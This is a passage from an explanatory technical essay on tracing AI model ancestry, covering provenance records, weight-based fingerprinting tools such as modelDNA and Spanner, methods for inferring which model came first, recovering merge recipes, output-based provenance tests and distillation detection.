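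CISA's guidance asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Friedman and Leiserson also want gaps recorded as "known unknowns", including models that unknown people have modified. An entry reading "parents of M unknown" would at least let the firm choose another model. But this depends on honesty, because a record that omits a parent without noting the gap looks just like the record of a model that never had one. TechInformed's headline on the July guidance, *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, makes a similar point.

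Friedman and Leiserson propose that governments and corporate buyers require suppliers to know what is in their products, as the payment card industry already does for software. That requirement could apply to the firm and perhaps, through the firm, to the maker of Q. It would not apply to hobbyists who sell nothing and have signed no contract. Naming a parent model on Hugging Face takes one line, yet nearly a third of the popular derived models that Chen and colleagues checked lacked that line. Far fewer people are likely to hash their training data and sign a statement.

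No one can fully repair the record of an existing model, either. The hobbyist could sign a statement today about a fine-tune from two years ago, but it would still rest on memory. For the millions of models already on the hub, stronger evidence has to come from tests on the models themselves.

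## Can a model's weights show what it was built from?

A model's weights usually show whether it shares ancestry with another model, because fine-tuning only slightly changes the numbers that earlier training set. If the hobbyist made F from I, the two files hold nearly the same values in the same places. An investigator with both files can compare them without the hobbyist's help, even if F's model card is blank.

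### Why descent leaves a trace

The simplest comparison is cosine similarity. Write each model's weights as one long list, a and b, and calculate:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal).

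Two unrelated lists of numbers have a cosine near zero because their positive and negative products mostly cancel out. For random lists of n numbers, the cosine is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.00024 for a single table of 16.8 million weights. Real models come close to this. Using *modelDNA*, its developers compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, with an unrelated model of the same shape and got a cosine of 0.003. The copy's cosine with its own original was 0.998.

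Fine-tuning barely lowers the cosine similarity between a model's weights and its parent's. Ritch found that the main weight tables of Qwen3-1.7B typically differ by 9.4% from those of its parent, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A change of that size in a random direction would leave a cosine similarity of about 0.996.

Training on the same text does not make two models' weights alike. Ritch compared two runs of Pythia-410M that began from the same random weights and trained on nearly identical text, using copies that the developers had saved throughout training and published. On Ritch's scale, which has a maximum of 1.571, the distance between the runs was 0 at the start, 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 after 143,000. Ritch concludes that the distance reflects ancestry, not shared data. But the runs had the same starting weights, so the result also means that enough training can erase the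 trace of a common start.

### The main signals

Cosine similarity needs tables of matching shape, and it fails if two files store the same model in a different order. The hidden units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them everywhere they appear changes the file but not the model's answers. The converter that produces GGUF files, a common format for running models on laptops, reorders rows in the attention tables of Llama-type models. (Attention is the part of a layer that determines which earlier tokens matter for the next one.) *modelDNA* had to reverse that reordering to get meaningful cosine similarities.

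The spread of the weights in each layer is a signal that depends little on their order. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), by a group calling itself Honest AGI, plots the standard deviation of each layer's attention tables from the first layer to the last. Related models have similar curves, with derived pairs correlating above 0.9 and unrelated pairs at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This signal was at issue in the 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. A 32-layer model gives only 32 points per curve, so unrelated models can look fairly similar, and a correlation means little without scores from unrelated pairs for comparison.

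Singular values are another such signal. Any table of weights acts like a rotation, then a stretch by a different amount in each direction, then a second rotation. The singular values are the amounts of stretch, and reordering the table's rows or columns changes only the rotations. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a fingerprint from the singular values of one type of table, the gates in each layer's feed-forward part, and finds that it stays stable through instruction tuning, quantisation and pruning. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses similar measurements to classify pairs of models as independently trained, from the same series, or fine-tuned from a shared base.

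Singular values discard a lot of information, though. *Training Leaves Traces* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for comparing singular values on a set of small GPT-2-style models (0.5 is guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation of related from unrelated pairs). Plain cosine similarity scored 1.0 on the same set.

A more precise option is to combine tables so that the order of the hidden units cancels out. *Training Leaves Traces* does this for the feed-forward part of each layer, which reads its input through a table W_in and writes its output through a table W_out. The product M = W_out W_in has one row and one column for each number passed between layers. Reordering the hidden units with a permutation matrix P changes W_in to P W_in and W_out to W_out Pᵀ, but M stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere).

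Training pushes these products towards a multiple of the identity matrix in all networks of this kind, related or not, so they can't be compared directly. The method first subtracts this shared part, which is the identity matrix multiplied by the average of M's diagonal entries. It then takes the cosine similarity between what remains in each pair of corresponding layers and averages the results. In the GPT-2 tests, the subtraction reduced the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

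The average against Llama-2-7B was 0.995 for Meta's own chat version, 0.996 for the fine-tune Vicuna, and 0.336 for CodeLlama, which had a long period of extra training on code. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored 0.0004 or less. The gap between related and unrelated models is large, but the formal test is weak. It calls a model related if it scores above every known unrelated model, and with seven of those, it can show only that the chance of a false match is at most 1 in 8. The method also requires both models to have the same depth and width.

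Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines five weight signals, including cosine similarity and the geometry of the token embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers). It misjudged 4 of 111 test pairs, all four involving extreme changes such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding the vocabulary. Cisco leaves tokenizers out of the score because unrelated models often share one, but the kit first runs a quick check that treats two models with identical architecture specifications as related. Cisco warns that a configuration file cannot show whether weights were copied. A check that relies on specifications alone would match Llama 2 with independently trained models that copy its architecture.

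### modelDNA: testing a small sample

Downloading a seven-billion-weight model takes about 15 GB. *modelDNA*, a free tool that two independent developers released in July 2026, needs 100 to 300 MB and about two minutes. It works as follows:

1. Read the header of the model's file, which lists every table with its shape and position. The hub lets programs request any part of a file, so the tool needs nothing else yet.
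2. Give each table a standard name based on its role, such as "attention query, layer 12", because developers use different names for the same part.
3. Calculate a starting number from the role and layer, and use it to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights.
4. Download only those blocks, along with the small normalisation tables, which the tool reads in full.
5. Save a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB.

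A model with 32 layers and seven large tables in each would have 224 tables, so the sample would contain about 117 million weights, or 235 MB at 16 bits each. A table's role, layer and size determine which blocks are sampled, regardless of its contents, so any two models of the same shape are sampled in the same places. The cosine between their samples estimates the cosine between their full tables.

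The tool compares fingerprints on four signals: the spread curves, the normalisation tables, the sampled cosines, and the 32 largest singular values in some of the layers. It then turns the four similarity scores into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

None of the four multipliers w₁ to w₄ can be negative, so greater similarity never lowers the probability. If the tool can't compute a signal, for example because the tables have different shapes, it substitutes the average score for unrelated models.

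The tool counts a probability of 0.90 or more as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports "same family, unresolved". It also does not choose between two related candidates whose probabilities are within 0.03 of each other. This can happen with a fine-tune of one version of Mistral-7B, because it matches the next version almost as well.

The developers tested the tool on real models whose makers had documented their parents outside the hub's metadata. It matched all 13 models in the main test to the right parent out of eight candidates. The lowest-scoring correct match, at 0.94, was Google's gemma-2b-it, the model whose missing link Chen and colleagues had noticed. None of 107 deliberately difficult wrong pairings reached 0.90, and the highest scored 0.66. *modelDNA* describes the unresolved band as empty in this test, but 0.66 falls inside it, so the tool would have labeled at least one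 unrelated pair "unresolved" instead of "no match".

The developers left two more models out of the main test because they expected the tool to fail on them. The tool returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers. The other model was a copy compressed in a format the tool can't unpack. The tool gave no verdict on it, although it still ranked the true parent first.

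The tool also identified one model's parent correctly but mislabelled how the model was derived from it. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b is a fine-tune, but its cosine similarity with Llama-2-7B is 0.9998, and the tool labelled it a quantised copy. The opposite error happens at 4 bits and below, where rounding moves the weights about as far as light fine-tuning does, so the tool might report Q as a fine-tune when it is only a compressed copy.

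Thirteen models is a small test. If the comparisons were independent, the tool could miss up to about 21% of true parents and still get 13 out of 13 right, and it could wrongly match up to about 2.8% of unrelated pairs and still make no errors in 107. Both figures are 95% confidence limits, and the real uncertainty is larger because many pairs involve the same models.

### Spanner: comparing models of different shapes

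Spanner, which Ritch published in November 2026, can compare models with different depths, widths and vocabularies. It can do this because almost all language models take in tokens and score tokens. The method has five steps.

1. Find the tokens that every model in the comparison knows. Ritch's main tests used 24,554.
2. In each layer, combine the tables into products that do not depend on the order or scale of the hidden units. There are two for attention, describing which tokens a layer attends to and what it passes on, and three for the feed-forward part.
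3. Turn each product F into a grid with a row and a column for each shared token. For a product that maps input to output, the grid is T = E F Uᵀ, where E is the model's input embedding table and U its output table. The grids are the same size for every model, however wide it is.
4. Compress each grid, which would have about 600 million entries, to 16,384 numbers. Join the compressed grids into one list for the layer's attention part and another for its feed-forward part.
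5. Compare the spans of the two models. A model's span is everything that can be made by adding its layers' lists together in any proportions.

The distance D is the angle between the spans:

D = arccos( ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ / √(r_A × r_B) )

P_A is the projection onto model A's span, r_A is the number of independent directions in that span, and ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ measures how much the two spans overlap. All of Ritch's figures so far use this distance, which has a maximum of π/2 (1.571), a right angle.

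For example, if someone deletes 4 of a model's 28 layers, the two models share the other 24. The fraction is then 24/√(28 × 24) = 0.926, and its arccosine is 0.388. Ritch tried this on Qwen3-1.7B and measured 0.3876. Duplicating layers gives a distance of 0, because a repeated list adds nothing to the span.

Ritch tested Spanner on 83 documented parent-child pairs, mixed with unrelated pairs of models from different companies. The AUROC was 0.9994, and Spanner found 82 of the 83 true pairs at a threshold that would wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs. Adding unrelated models from the same company, which are harder to tell apart, lowered the AUROC to 0.9955 and the number of true pairs found to 78.

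The one miss in the easier test was Meta's pruned and distilled Llama-3.2-1B. Other heavy changes push models most of the way towards looking unrelated:

| Relationship | Pairs | Median D |
|---|---|---|
| Merge and one of its parents | 32 | 0.146 |
| Parent and a copy with narrower layers | 3 | 1.056 |
| Parent and a child with long further pretraining | 9 | 1.441 |
| Independently trained models | 6,432 | 1.568 |

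A high distance is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, while a low one is strong evidence that they share weights. On the test pairs from *Who Built This Model?*, Spanner had an AUROC of 0.889 for telling same-series models from fully independent ones. That paper's own method had 0.770 in Ritch's rerun, though the paper gives 0.850. But developers mostly pretrain the models in a series separately, so most of the similarity that either method detects within a series does not come from weight descent.

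Spanner is also cheap to run. Comparing 1,000 models of eight billion weights with one another takes about 17 hours and costs about $30 on a rented graphics processor. Another method, AWM, scored slightly higher on AWM's own benchmark (1.000 against 0.991), but Ritch estimates that the same job would take AWM 86 days and cost $3,704. Spanner is faster because it compresses each model only once, after which each comparison takes milliseconds. The $30 excludes the cost of downloading the models, roughly 16 terabytes.

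### Checking the hub's labels

Ritch used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face. Two of the models looked completely unrelated to their listed parents, with a distance of 1.5706. They were gemma-2-2b-it-mic, whose listed parent is Google's gemma-2-2b-it, and Llama-3.2-0.5B-Instruct, whose listed parent is Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

These labels may be correct. The second model's name suggests that it is half the size of its listed parent, and Spanner misses pruning followed by heavy retraining. Ritch claims only that the weights can't confirm the labels, not that either is false.

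In several other cases, the listed parent was a close relative but another model was much closer:

| Model | Listed parent | Distance | Closest match | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPO (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.287 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.003–0.004 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | Disctil-Qwen3-1.7B | 0.062 | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.004 |
| Dualmind-Qwen-1.7B-Thinking | DualMinded-Qwen3-1.7B | 0.063 | Qwen3-1.7B-Thinking-Distil | 0.005 |
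| Qwen3-1.7B-Base-pruned-medium | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.056 | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.034 |

The last row looks like a tie because pruning makes both distances large. Ritch resolved this by comparing the surviving weights directly. These weights differed from Qwen3-1.7B by 0.1% and from the listed parent by 9.7%. The file is also an exact copy of another model on the hub, whose name doesn't include the word "Base".

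Mistakes like these can mislead people about a model's safeguards. Qwen3-1.7B-Base is the pretrained model, and Qwen3-1.7B is the conversational version, which Alibaba trained further. Someone who relied on the FRPO labels would wrongly assume that the eight models had inherited whatever safeguards the further training added.

Two contradictions in 101 labels is a rate of about 2%, close to the error rate of just under 3% that Chen and colleagues found when they checked declared parents by hand. The agreement is encouraging, but Ritch's models were not a random sample and Qwen derivatives dominate their lineages, so it can't support an estimate of the error rate across the whole hub.

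### Which model came first

Cosines and distances are symmetric, so they can show that F and I are related but not which was made from the other. On their own, they therefore cannot settle a dispute in which each side accuses the other of copying.

One approach looks for something that changes in a consistent direction during training. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, use kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie far from the average:

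kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight in the table, and E means averaging over the table. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during pretraining, when the model learns varied material, and falls during fine-tuning on narrower data. So if one of two models was fine-tuned from the other, the one with the higher kurtosis should be the parent.

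Their method, MoTHer, rebuilds whole family trees. It calculates the distance between each pair of models, adds a penalty to any link that runs against the kurtosis rule, and finds the tree with the smallest total. On 105 fully fine-tuned image classifiers from five families, it correctly identified 94% of the links, including their direction. It also recovered all but one of the links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For that test, the researchers reversed the rule because they knew each version was a better general model than the last, not a specialised one. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of training took place can't tell which way to apply the rule.

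The kurtosis rule works less well on language models. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested it on 176 models from 16 families. It correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Their own method uses a third member of the family as a witness. Take just three weights from each of these models:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
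|---|---|---|---|
| I | 5.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| F | 5.2 | 3.1 | −4.0 |
| G | 4.9 | 3.2 | −4.0 |

Suppose the investigator knows that one of I and F is the parent of the other, but not which, and has G as the witness. From I, the step to F is (0.2, 0.1, 0) and the step to G is (−0.1, 0.2, 0). These are at right angles, with a cosine of 0, because the hobbyists trained on different data and moved the weights in different directions. From F, the step to I is (−0.2, −0.1, 0) and the step to G is (−0.3, 0.1, 0). Their cosine is 0.71, because the step from F to G includes undoing F's fine-tuning. The model with the lower cosine is the parent, which here is I.

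In real families, the average cosine was 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child. The rule got 95.3% of pairs right with one witness and 99.4% when averaging over every available witness. Of the 73 single-witness errors, 34 came from one family, the very small SmolLM2-135M. The rule can fail if F changed much less than G did, or if the two changed in similar directions, perhaps because they trained on similar data.

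The method also needs at least one other known member of the family to compare I and F with. Li and colleagues checked their results against parent labels and descriptions on Hugging Face, so their accuracy figures depend on labels like the ones Ritch found reason to doubt. They tested the order of longer chains on models they trained themselves, and got all five right.

Telling a parent from a grandparent is a separate problem. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, a paper at the security conference USENIX Security, combine weights with answers. Given a suspected parent P and child C, they build a third model from the difference:

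θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

θ₀ is the set of weights from which P's own training started. If C really came from P, the third model should contain roughly what P knew and C lost. The researchers put 300 questions to all three models, collect five answers to each, and convert the answers to numbers. A small trained network then combines the results from C and the third model and checks how closely they match P's.

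In one group of image classifiers, true parents mostly scored around 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57, great-grandparents 0.39 to 0.45, and unrelated models 0.20 or less. On models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, the test caught 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. It is much more demanding than comparing weights alone, because it requires running all three models and training the network on pairs whose relationship is already known. For the Llama family, the random starting weights were not public, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B itself as θ₀ and treated its fine-tunes as the parents.

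### Reading a merge's recipe

A merge such as M has several parents, and a single best match can identify only one of them. The witness method can usually place a merge among the root's descendants but can't identify the models that were merged. *modelDNA* can identify them if the investigator supplies a list of candidates.

Most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions. If y is the merge and x₁, x₂ and so on are the candidates, then:

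y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, with a₁ + a₂ + … = 1

The tool samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so the equation holds for the samples as well as for the full weights. An ordinary least-squares fit then finds the proportions by choosing the values of a that minimize the total squared error.

Fitting the weights as they stand gives poor answers, because the candidates are nearly identical. In the example, F and G have a cosine of 0.999. Exchanging a little of one for a little of the other hardly changes the total, so a tiny error in the data can shift the answer a long way. The solution is to use the rule that the proportions add up to 1. Call the shared base x₀ and replace its share with one minus all the others:

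y − x₀ ≈ a₁(x₁ − x₀) + a₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

The fit now uses only the changes each fine-tuning run made to the weights. These changes, called task vectors, point in nearly unrelated directions, so the fit can easily separate them.

Suppose M's maker used 70% of F and 30% of G. M's three weights are then (5.11, 3.13, −4.00). Subtracting I leaves:

- M − I = (0.11, 0.13, 0)
- F − I = (0.20, 0.10, 0)
- G − I = (−0.10, 0.20, 0)

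The vectors for F and G are at right angles, so each share can be calculated separately. F's share is (0.11 × 0.20 + 0.13 × 0.10) / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.035 / 0.05 = 0.7. G's share is (0.13 × 0.20 − 0.11 × 0.10) / 0.05 = 0.015 / 0.05 = 0.3. This correctly leaves nothing for I.

Suppose rounding changes M's third weight from −4.00 to −4.04, an error of 1%. A plain fit on the original numbers that doesn't require the shares to total 100% gives 29% I, 44% F and 28% G, which is the wrong mixture even though it reproduces all three of M's weights exactly. The fit on the differences still gives 70% and 30% and treats the 0.04 as leftover error. This example makes the contrast as clear as possible because the error falls on a weight that neither hobbyist changed. In a real model, errors affect weights throughout the model, but the fit uses about half a million sampled weights, and most of the errors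 average out.

The developers checked the method against merges whose makers had published their recipes. Monarch-7B merges three fine-tunes in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B used proportions that varied from layer to layer, with opposite patterns for the attention and feed-forward parts. The recovered attention pattern had a correlation of 0.999 with the published one.

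Even with the right proportions, the tool returned "ambiguous" for Monarch-7B instead of certifying it as a merge. It certifies a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25%, because an irrelevant second parent always improves the fit a little by chance. Monarch's mixture removed only 21.9%. Its maker had used a merging method that randomly drops some of each parent's changes, which adds noise, and two of the parents had changed in almost the same way. The 30% threshold leaves some real merges uncertified so that fewer ordinary fine-tunes are mislabeled as merges.

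Results are misleading if the true parent is missing from the candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B alone. When the developers included Monarch-7B among the candidates, the tool gave it a share of 1.000 and the decoys almost nothing. When they listed only more distant ancestors, the tool spread the shares among them and gave one grandparent 0.44. That figure reflects how much of the grandparent's fine-tuning survived in its descendants, not its proportion in a merge. The tool did not label the result a merge, but someone reading only the shares could easily mistake it for one.

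The firm in the example could probably use the weights in Q's file to trace Q to the family of I and B, which is what the firm needs to know if company A announces a backdoor. To find out that F and G were involved, it would need a list of candidates that included both. Model I might have thousands of children on a hub, so someone would have to think of adding F and G to the list.

### When a match is strong enough to act on

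Even a low error rate on a benchmark can produce many false matches in a large search. Comparing every pair among 1,000 unrelated models takes 499,500 comparisons. At the setting where Spanner wrongly matches 1% of pairs, that would produce about 5,000 false links. A stricter threshold would remove most of them but would also miss more derived models that went through long retraining. Large searches are therefore better for finding pairs to examine than for determining whether they are related. A second test should use a different signal, as Ritch did when comparing weights directly.

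*modelDNA* is designed on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. Its reports describe weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given model, and include the scores of unrelated pairs for comparison. It flags a model card only if the card names a parent that the weights clearly contradict, not if the parent field is blank.

All of these methods are less reliable against a publisher who deliberately disguises a model's weights, and Ritch did not test Spanner against one.

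A scan of F that found no match would also not prove that the hobbyist trained F from scratch. The reference collection that comes with *modelDNA* covers 37 base models, and Cisco's covers about 150. Even a perfect comparison would find no match for a model whose parent isn't in the collection. Comparing weights also can't link a distilled model to its teacher if the distilled model started from random weights.

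## Can ancestry be shown from outputs alone, and can distillation be traced?

Comparing weights requires the suspect model's file, and many models never leave their owner's servers. Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot, S, through a programming interface (API), and company A suspects that S is a fine-tuned version of A's model I. A can send S prompts and read the answers, but it cannot download S. The answers provide some evidence of descent, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. But two models can also answer alike because they were trained on similar text, or because one was trained on the other's answers.

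### Counting matching answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, tackle this with a statistical test. Company A could apply it to S as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
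2. Send them to S, to I, and to a set of control models that do similar work to I but cannot be ancestors of S.
3. Keep only the first token of each answer, and calculate how often I's token matches S's. If the API varies its answers at random, repeat each prompt and keep the commonest token.
4. Calculate the same rate for every control model.
5. Conclude that S descends from I only if I's rate is significantly higher than every control's.

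The controls are needed because no fixed rate of agreement proves descent. In one of the researchers' collections, the two most similar pretrained models gave the same token on 64% of random prompts.

The comparison with each control is a z-test. If I matches S at rate μ, a control matches S at rate μ_c, and p is the average of the two, then over T prompts:

z = (μ − μ_c) / √(2p(1 − p)/T)

Suppose I matches S on 52% of prompts and the closest control on 41%. With 1,000 prompts, z is 4.9, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. With 100 prompts, z is only 1.6, and chance alone would produce such a gap about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Running many tests makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so the method applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets stricter limits for all but the weakest result.

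Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face, totalling more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights each. Their task was harder than company A's because they named no suspect, so the test had to pick the parent from all the pretrained models in the collection (10 in one, 57 in the other). With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true ones. When the researchers did name a suspected parent, close to 100% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found about the same share of true parents.

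Precision was about 95% with up to 1,000 prompts, then slipped because a larger sample also picks up faint similarities between unrelated models. Recall is limited too, because the test can identify the true parent only when it is the most similar model, which was the case 93% of the time in one collection and 89% in the other. Favouring prompts on which the known models disagree gave about the same accuracy with 500 prompts instead of 3,000.

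The choice of controls matters much more. With four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. Company A would need other medical models among its controls. Otherwise S might look like a relative of I just because both give the usual medical answers and the controls don't.

The researchers did not try the test against someone who deliberately alters a model's answers to hide its origin, and their largest models are small by current standards. Agreement between two models is symmetric, so it can't show whether S came from I or I from S. The test also names at most one parent, so it can't identify all the parents of a merge such as M. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that instead returns a set of models, built to contain every true relative with at least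 a chosen probability. For M, it should return F and G, along with their ancestors if those are among the candidates.

### Drawing a family tree from answers

PhyloLM (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2025) samples each model's answers to a fixed list of prompts and measures how much the answers differ between every pair of models. It then turns these distances into a tree with neighbour joining, a method biologists use to build trees of species. With the published settings, each model answers each of 128 mathematical prompts 32 times, and PhyloLM reads only five tokens of each answer.

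In such a tree every model sits at the tip of a branch, so I and F would appear as neighbouring tips and the tree would not show that one is the other's parent. Ritch ran PhyloLM on the 83 parent-child pairs used to test Spanner, and it had an AUROC of 0.912. It found 66% of the true pairs at a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, whereas Spanner missed only one pair. PhyloLM also rebuilt 20 of 49 known families exactly, against 35 for Spanner. Anyone who has the weights should therefore start with them.

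Outputs show ancestry better than weights do for some heavily altered models. Nine models that went through long further pretraining had weights almost as far from their parents' as those of unrelated models are. Their median distance from their parents by outputs was 0.430, well below the 0.779 typical of unrelated models from one company. Two models that their makers had pruned and then distilled showed the same pattern, with a median output distance of 0.441.

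### Finding the direction from probabilities

Some interfaces return the probability a model assigns to any text the user supplies, which is more access than a chat window gives and less than having the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that uses these probabilities to infer which model came first. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, and the model's descendants inherit most of that increase.

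For each fine-tuning task, TRACE takes sample text and calculates how much better the possible child predicts it than the possible parent does. A true parent should differ from its child on exactly one task, the one that made the child. The score for a pair is therefore:

score = largest gain − max(second-largest gain, size of the largest loss)

Take the example chain and suppose that each round of fine-tuning adds 0.5 to a model's average log-probability per token on its own task. These are the results when F is the child:

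| Possible parent of F | Gain on conversation | Gain on medicine | Gain on Japanese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Model I correctly scores highest as the parent of F. Reversing the pair, with F as the parent of I, gives a loss of 0.5 on medicine and a score of −0.5, so the method also gets the direction right. TRACE scores every ordered pair and then finds the tree with the highest total score.

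Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE on 25 small trees of seven or nine models. When they probed with the training examples, TRACE gave 74% of the models the right parent, against 62% for a tree built from matching answers. With fresh examples of the same kind, the figures fell to 56% and 51%. A random choice would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. Company A would have to use fresh examples, because it can't get the data behind S.

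The method also assumes that the investigator knows every task in the family's history and has every model in the family, and it can't handle merges. On the same trees, measuring distances between the weights recovered every link, though not its direction. TRACE is an early result, but it shows that outputs can hold evidence about direction.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

A student model may share nothing with its teacher except some of the text it trained on, so a search of the weights finds nothing. Ritch measured a set of models both ways:

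| Relationship | Median distance by weights (Spanner) | Median distance by outputs (PhyloLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its parent | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Student and the model it started from | 0.478 | 0.523 |
| Student and its teacher | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| The student's starting model and the same teacher | 1.568 | 0.796 |
| Unrelated models, same company | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models, different companies | 1.568 | 1.159 |

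The two columns use different scales, so only values within the same column can be compared. The outputs of students and their teachers are somewhat more similar than those of unrelated models from different companies, but less similar than those of unrelated models from the same company. A threshold loose enough to flag the typical student-teacher pair would therefore also flag more than half of the unrelated same-company pairs.

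In the fourth row, the median distance between students and their teachers rose from 0.796 before distillation to 0.987 afterwards. Taken literally, this means that distillation made the students less like their teachers. But the comparison covers only seven student-teacher pairs by outputs, and the uncertainty runs from 0.450 to 1.732, so the rise may be noise. Five tokens of an answer may also be too few to show what a student learns from pages of its teacher's reasoning. Either way, similar behaviour by this measure is not evidence of distillation, and different behaviour doesn't rule it out.

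### Comparing a student with its earlier self

More recent tests look for the change that distillation causes instead of the resemblance it leaves. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, need an earlier version of the suspect, called the reference. They collect answers from several possible teachers and calculate how much more probable each answer is under the suspect than under the reference:

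score for a teacher = average of [log p_suspect(answer) − log p_reference(answer)]

The logs are averages per token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reference is the model it started from, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If training made R1's answers much more probable but barely changed the probability of Llama's or Claude's answers, R1 is the likely teacher. The investigator needs probabilities from the suspect and the reference, but only text from the candidate teachers, so the method can in principle test an open model against a closed teacher.

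The reference greatly improves accuracy. In experiments with small students and four possible teachers, scoring the answers under the suspect alone picked the right teacher in 29% of cases when that teacher was Llama-3.3-70B, and never when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Some text is easy for any model to predict, and that hid the signal. Subtracting the reference's score raised accuracy to 100% for all three teachers. The right teacher ranked first even when the student had trained on only 32 of its answers. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models tested whose makers had said they trained on R1's output.

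Picking the best candidate assumes that one of them is guilty. To decide whether there was any distillation at all, the researchers require the top candidate to beat the runner-up by a set margin on two different collections of prompts. They then removed the real teacher from the list, so that any name the test gave would be a false accusation:

| Real teacher | Students correctly detected | False accusations, teacher seen when setting the margin | False accusations, teacher not seen |
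|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning before they answer, which seems to leave a strong mark on their students. Llama does not write out long reasoning, and the test missed six of its seven students. The last column is the most worrying, because an investigator facing a new teacher would accuse an innocent model about a quarter of the time. Even 0 false accusations in 19 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. The test detected six of the seven public models and made no false accusations.

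More fundamentally, the method's success at naming the teacher fell from 100% to zero when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. Companies that sell closed reasoning models are the most likely to complain of distillation, and they often show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on models whose history is in doubt. R1 ranked first as a teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top as teachers of R1. o1 uses unusual characters more than other models do, and R1 turned out to predict them. But the reference model for R1 was a much smaller and older DeepSeek model, and the one for GPT-OSS was GPT-2 XL, a very poor reference. The researchers call these results preliminary. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, employs one of the researchers and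 helped to fund the work.

*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) replaces the earlier version with "shadow" models that the investigator trains, some on the teacher's reasoning and others only on correct answers. The investigator then checks which group the suspect resembles by measuring how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, which means accepting a 2% chance of wrongly identifying an independent model as distilled. The experiment covered only one teacher (Qwen2.5-7B) and one kind of student, and the investigator must know enough about the suspect to train shadow models that resemble it.

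### Marking the answers in advance

A provider can make distillation easier to detect by adding a watermark to its model's answers. The software that picks each token slightly favours some tokens over others, according to a secret key and the previous few tokens. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of the text picks up the same bias, and the provider can test for it.

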